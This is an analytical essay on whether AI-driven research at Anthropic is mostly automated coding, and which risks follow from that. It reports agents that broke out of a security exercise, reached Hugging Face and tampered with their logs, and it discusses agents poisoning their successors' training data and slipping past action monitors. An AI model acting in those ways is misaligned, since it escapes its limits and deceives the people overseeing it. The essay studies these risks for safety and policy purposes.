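Cotra's second step assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can give its researchers many more chips without changing that trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably did this. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they have more ideas ready to test, so the company has a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion.

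Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. If AI multiplies labour by the same factor as the company multiplies research compute, labour contributes 55 per cent of the resulting speedup and compute 45 per cent, on a logarithmic scale. He applies this split to the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, which leaves 44 per cent for AI itself (0.55 × 80) and 36 per cent for research compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20 per cent.

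This also greatly reduces the researcher uplift that Cotra's argument requires. In the middle row of the table, software progress is 2.8 times as fast as before. Under Greenblatt's formula, that requires an uplift of 6.5 if research compute stays on its old trend, but only 2.8 if research compute also grows to 2.8 times its old trend.

Tadepalli bases the increase in compute on what a sensible company would do, not on records of what Anthropic did. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, he also assumes that each additional chip costs the same. This is probably false, because the company has to buy the chips or take them from training runs and paying customers. If the cost rises as the company uses more chips, it will expand research compute by less, and AI's share will be larger. In Barlark's account, AI's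 share reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling.

Anthropic certainly has more compute than before. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that spending covers training and serving customers as well as research. Research compute was already growing before October 2025, so Tadepalli's argument requires it to have grown faster afterwards, and we can't tell from total spending whether it did.

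METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra experiments, and METR's 80 per cent could be right. Tadepalli's split is more useful for judging a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. In his account, with that stock fixed, an uplift of 2.8 would have made software progress only about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.9.

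### What limits researchers now

METR's interviews contain some evidence about what still limits research once AI writes the code. Barlark quotes one Anthropic researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and a third said AI let people try many more experiments at the same time. These are a few remarks from people at one company, though they have less to gain from admitting AI's limits than from praising its abilities.

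The remarks fit the weak claim, that most working hours in AI research go to software. If coding used to take most of a researcher's week, cutting that time to almost nothing would leave her limited by how fast she could think of good ideas or find chips to test them on. A researcher's complaint about scarce compute does not contradict METR's finding that experiment compute is unlikely to block progress over the next year, because chips can be scarce for each researcher while the company keeps buying more. Tadepalli explains the finding the same way.

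The middle claim, that a software engineer's skills suffice for nearly all the work, depends more on the size of the uplift. By Amdahl's law, AI can make someone ten times as productive only if it speeds up at least 90 per cent of their work. If Cotra's estimate is right, either software took up almost all of a researcher's time or AI now also helps with much of the rest, such as reading results and planning experiments. If Tadepalli's account is right and the uplift is closer to 2.8 times, AI needs to speed up only about 64 per cent of the work, slightly more than the 60 per cent used earlier to illustrate the weak claim. These percentages are rough, because researchers who switch to methods that use more code could reach either uplift with a smaller share.

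The strong claim, that automating software engineering automates the research, has the least support. Anthropic's researchers say that code no longer holds them back, but they still have to supply the ideas, and METR found that the company's research progress comes mainly from people assisted by AI.

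## Which dangers depend on the answer

At Anthropic, AI now does most of the coding, while people still supply most of the ideas. Some of the dangers people associate with automated AI research could arise in a company that works this way, but others require AI that can also supply the ideas.

An intelligence explosion could cause three harms, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI abilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of AI systems, and one company or state could gain power that nobody else can check. Each harm also has a milder form that could occur without an intelligence explosion and depends less on the claim that AI research is software engineering.

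### Loss of control after a sudden jump

The best-known danger involves four steps:

1. AI systems take over all of AI research, including the choice of experiments and the reading of results.
2. Each generation speeds up the next by enough for progress to keep accelerating.
3. Within months, a company has systems far more capable than any it has learned to test or supervise.
4. Some of these systems are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and people can no longer stop them.

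Chan and colleagues estimate how large the first two steps could be. They put OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In an earlier test, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by that figure gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's, and that OpenAI would use none of its capacity to serve customers.

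For the second step, they take past estimates of the returns to research and assume that chips and data never run short. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. Efficiency would double about nine times in that period, compared with fewer than four times at today's pace. But for two of the three fields used in the estimate, the plausible range of returns includes values at which progress would slow down.

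This danger requires AI with research judgement. If the strong claim is true, AI that can automate software engineering will also have that judgement, and the first step is close. The middle claim makes an explosion almost as likely as the strong claim does, but if only the weak claim is true, the sudden jump can't happen until some other system acquires judgement. So the strong claim affects when this could happen more than whether it could.

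The fourth step needs separate support, because fast progress makes systems more capable without making them misaligned, though it leaves less time to find and fix misalignment. Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the jump might be less dangerous. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people a warning. It could also speed up work on safety.

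They judge that AI's help with research is not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems "are likely approaching that threshold". They base this on Cunningham's calculation, in which the loop had a little over half the strength it needed. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled makes their judgement look more plausible than it did in September. But crossing Cunningham's threshold would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. It marks the point where progress can accelerate without more chips or staff, which Chan and colleagues treat as a necessary condition for one.

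### Safety work and institutions that fall behind

A steady acceleration could also be dangerous. If AI progress becomes two to five times as fast and stays at that pace, new models will arrive sooner, but the people who test them, write laws about them and build defences against them may work no faster than before. In the three years it takes to pass a law, AI would advance as much as it would have in six to fifteen years at the old pace.

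Testing has the same problem. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and outside experts need six weeks to examine it. At five times the pace, a new model arrives every 24 days, before the experts have finished examining the last one. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez also says in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the model still under examination may already be helping to build the next one.

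A twofold acceleration requires little more than the weak claim to be true. If software engineering takes 60 per cent of researchers' time, perfect coding agents make researchers 2.5 times as productive. If the company also expands its research compute to match, software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. Overall progress is then 1.75 times as fast, assuming that software progress used to provide half of it. A fivefold acceleration would require software progress to be nine times as fast, which needs something close to the middle claim and many more chips, but still doesn't require AI to choose the experiments.

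Chan and colleagues point out that defences will fall further behind in some fields than in others. In computer security, both attackers and defenders can work at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

Safety research might fall behind even inside the company that is speeding up. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents can do 95 per cent of the work of making models more capable but only 60 per cent of the work of making them safe, and that they do it ten times as fast as people. By Amdahl's law, capability researchers become 6.9 times as productive and safety researchers only 2.2 times. If safety work depends more on judgement, automating engineering alone would widen the gap between capability and safety research. Automating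 judgement too might narrow it again.

The agents that trained bad behaviour out of small models did well at safety research when people supplied good tests. But Anthropic says that some safety research relies more heavily on human expertise, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In one week of July 2026, safety took up about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the computing power used for research done by AI systems. These estimates, which Anthropic calls conservative, suggest that the company devotes a larger share of its agents' work to safety than of its research as a whole, though most of the agents' work is still on other things.

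### Systems that shape their successors

Agents now write much of the code and some of the data used to train the next model. A misaligned agent could add training examples that give the next model the same aims, or weaken a test that would have revealed those aims. Chan and colleagues call this poisoning the development of successors. The next model would then do even more of the work on its own successor.

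This danger could exist even if the weak claim were false and progress didn't accelerate. If coding took up only a fifth of researchers' time, agents that wrote the code without anyone checking it could still influence the next model.

Some of the necessary conditions already exist. At CSET's July 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. Companies also use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. CSET expects that as agents do more of this work, they will leave fewer records that people can follow, and people will have less time to read them.

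Anthropic's agents make too many decisions for people to review them all. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents that month. At five seconds each, reading a billion decisions would take about 8,700 people working full-time for a month. Instead, an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out. According to BusinessToday, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system checks the records afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

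The monitor could be blocking so few actions because the agents almost always behave well, or because it misses subtle problems. A deliberately biased set of training examples, for instance, might look like any other set.

Successful sabotage may take some research skill. To give the next model a particular aim without anyone noticing, an agent would have to predict how the training data will affect the model, and today's agents often predict the results of experiments poorly. An agent can do accidental damage without this skill, for example by writing a faulty grading program that teaches the next model to cheat. People who still direct the research might notice that the new model behaves strangely, but they would have to rely partly on tests that agents wrote and ran.

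### Power for whoever automates first

Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. A state with a modest lead in military research could use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, for example in cyberattacks. Rivals who expected this might attack first. A small group with secret access to the best systems could also use them to persuade key officials.

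Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If everyone's progress doubles in speed, and the followers speed up four months after the leader, they are still four months behind. Those four months now contain eight months' worth of progress at the old pace, but the gap in progress then stops growing. In an intelligence explosion, the same four months would contain more and more progress, and the leader could gain abilities that its rivals can't match or defend against.

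Automated engineering alone could still concentrate power, partly through secrecy. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so outsiders were judging the company by weaker models than its staff were using. CSET's participants worried that faster research would widen this gap and make it harder for outsiders to play a useful part.

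The other is that an organisation that needs fewer employees has fewer people who could refuse an order or warn the public. Chan and colleagues make this point about states that automate important functions, and it seems to apply to AI companies too. But if research still depends on human judgement, the company needs its senior researchers to cooperate. This gives some protection against a single leader, but less against the senior researchers themselves.

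### Dangers that would exist anyway

People can misuse existing models whether or not AI research is mostly software engineering. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that the filters had been off in 133 million chats with contractors over the eleven months until April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Any risk this created came from access to a capable model without a working safeguard, and would have been the same if no AI system had ever helped with AI research.

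Current agents can also do harm on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate computer security exercises. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This required strong software skills and weak containment, but it didn't require AI to improve AI.

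Faster research could still make both dangers worse by producing more capable models sooner. Software skill is also useful for hacking, so better coding agents increase the danger from cyberattacks even if they contribute nothing to AI research.

| Danger | What it needs | What remains if AI automates engineering but not judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control after a sudden jump | Automation of all or nearly all AI research, and progress that compounds; close if the strong claim is true | A one-time speed-up, until some system acquires judgement |
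| Safety work and institutions fall behind | Little more than the weak claim for twice the pace; something near the middle claim for five times | Nearly all of it, and perhaps a wider gap between safety and capability |
| Misaligned systems shape their successors | Agents that write training code and data without human review, which is less than the weak claim | Most of it, though people might notice odd results |
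| Power for whoever automates first | Full automation for a decisive lead; the weak claim for a longer lead and a smaller staff | A longer lead, more secrecy and a powerful group of senior researchers |
| Misuse of existing models | None of the claims | All of it |
| Harm by current agents | None of the claims | All of it |

### Who could join in

The number of organisations that could automate AI research also depends on what the work consists of. Companies now compete for a small number of experienced researchers, and this shortage keeps most other organisations out. If the work is ordinary software engineering that agents can do, a newcomer needs a good enough model and enough chips, and the shortage of researchers protects the leading companies much less.

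Greenblatt's formula gives an idea of how much more important chips would become once agents do the research. Under it, a rival with equally good researchers but a tenth of the leader's chips moves at about 35 per cent of the leader's pace while people do the research. Once agents do it, the number of workers depends on chips too, so the rival has a tenth of the workers as well as a tenth of the experiments, and moves at a tenth of the leader's pace.

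This makes chips a more useful point of control for governments. Chan and colleagues propose more oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular workloads in an emergency. They warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

By the same arithmetic, few organisations could probably compete at the frontier, because few have enough chips. Know-how may also stay concentrated, because experience with the largest training runs is rarely written down and the most capable agents are often unreleased. The Athanor campaign is good evidence that newcomers can match older systems cheaply, but because it relied on data from stronger models, it is weak evidence that they could overtake the leaders.

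If AI automates engineering but not judgement, experienced researchers become more valuable because each can direct more work. Employing them would then protect the leaders' advantage better than it does now. If the strong claim is true, a thief who copied a model's weights would get the equivalent of a whole research staff, but would still need chips to run it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra, reaching this threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI that automates research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

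Agents that did all the coding and none of the planning could meet both conditions, so the threshold can detect automated engineering even without automated research. It does so only after engineering has had a large effect, or when the company expects one. It can't show whether agents have also begun to supply judgement.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report addressed the narrower question of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research in any field. The company said this posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It called the report's own evidence inadequate. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which could add to the danger, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a no.

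In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

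Small measurement errors matter when the threshold is exactly 2. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated and could no longer help much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

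In early November Anthropic told investors, in the prospectus for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment, which bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A document dated 9 November says that Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest released model, has probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the document is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

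Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Both measures address dangers that automated engineering creates, though neither gives outside institutions more time. Monitoring could catch agents that tamper with their successors, and better security would make it harder for a rival to acquire an automated workforce.

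Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that Anthropic's current policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't show that risks are under control. He adds that a second, weaker framework contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses models internally. If he is right, that is a serious gap, because agents that do AI research can cause harm before any customer has access to them.

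### What outsiders could measure

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework separates engineering from research more clearly than Anthropic's threshold does. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. Automated engineering would therefore reach "High", but it would reach "Critical" only if it made progress about five times as fast as in 2024.

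Anthropic's index of how much research AI leads could also help. It rates work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. The 26 per cent that Claude "leads" is at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The total doesn't show what kind of work this is. Separate figures for writing code, designing experiments and choosing directions would show whether AI leads nearly all the engineering but little of the research.

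CSET similarly assigns tasks such as forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and allocating compute to research scientists, and writing code, fixing bugs and generating datasets to research engineers. It proposes three groups of indicators: general measures of AI ability, tests of skills specific to AI research, and signs of how far automation has gone inside companies. General measures probably wouldn't distinguish engineering from research, and most of the tests specific to AI research come with a goal and a score. Indicators from inside companies are the most promising, if they record the scientists' tasks separately.

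CSET warns that better data may not end the disagreement. If coding were rapidly automated, someone who thinks research is mostly engineering would take it as a sign that the rest will soon follow, while someone who thinks judgement is the main obstacle would have expected the same data and would still predict a plateau. Data on how well agents perform scientists' tasks would distinguish the two views better than more data on coding.

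Most such data now comes from patchy, voluntary releases. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report the share of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of efficiency gains, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and agents. The spending breakdown would help show whether an acceleration came from AI or from extra research chips. The reports would also cover how companies oversee agents in high-stakes decisions, which is relevant to the danger of tampering even if AI progress doesn't accelerate.

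Outside reviewers learn much more when they can check the underlying records. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. For the assessment of research speed, METR staff could examine the company's own data. Access matters because outsiders can be badly wrong. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The same piece suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

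Dean Ball's four premises assume that the laboratories are telling the truth about automation. He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite the paper in support of placing independent auditors inside some of these companies. An auditor with access to research records could compare the experiments that agents chose with those that people chose, and see which led to better models. If the agents' choices turned out as well as the people's, AI would be taking over research judgement as well as engineering.
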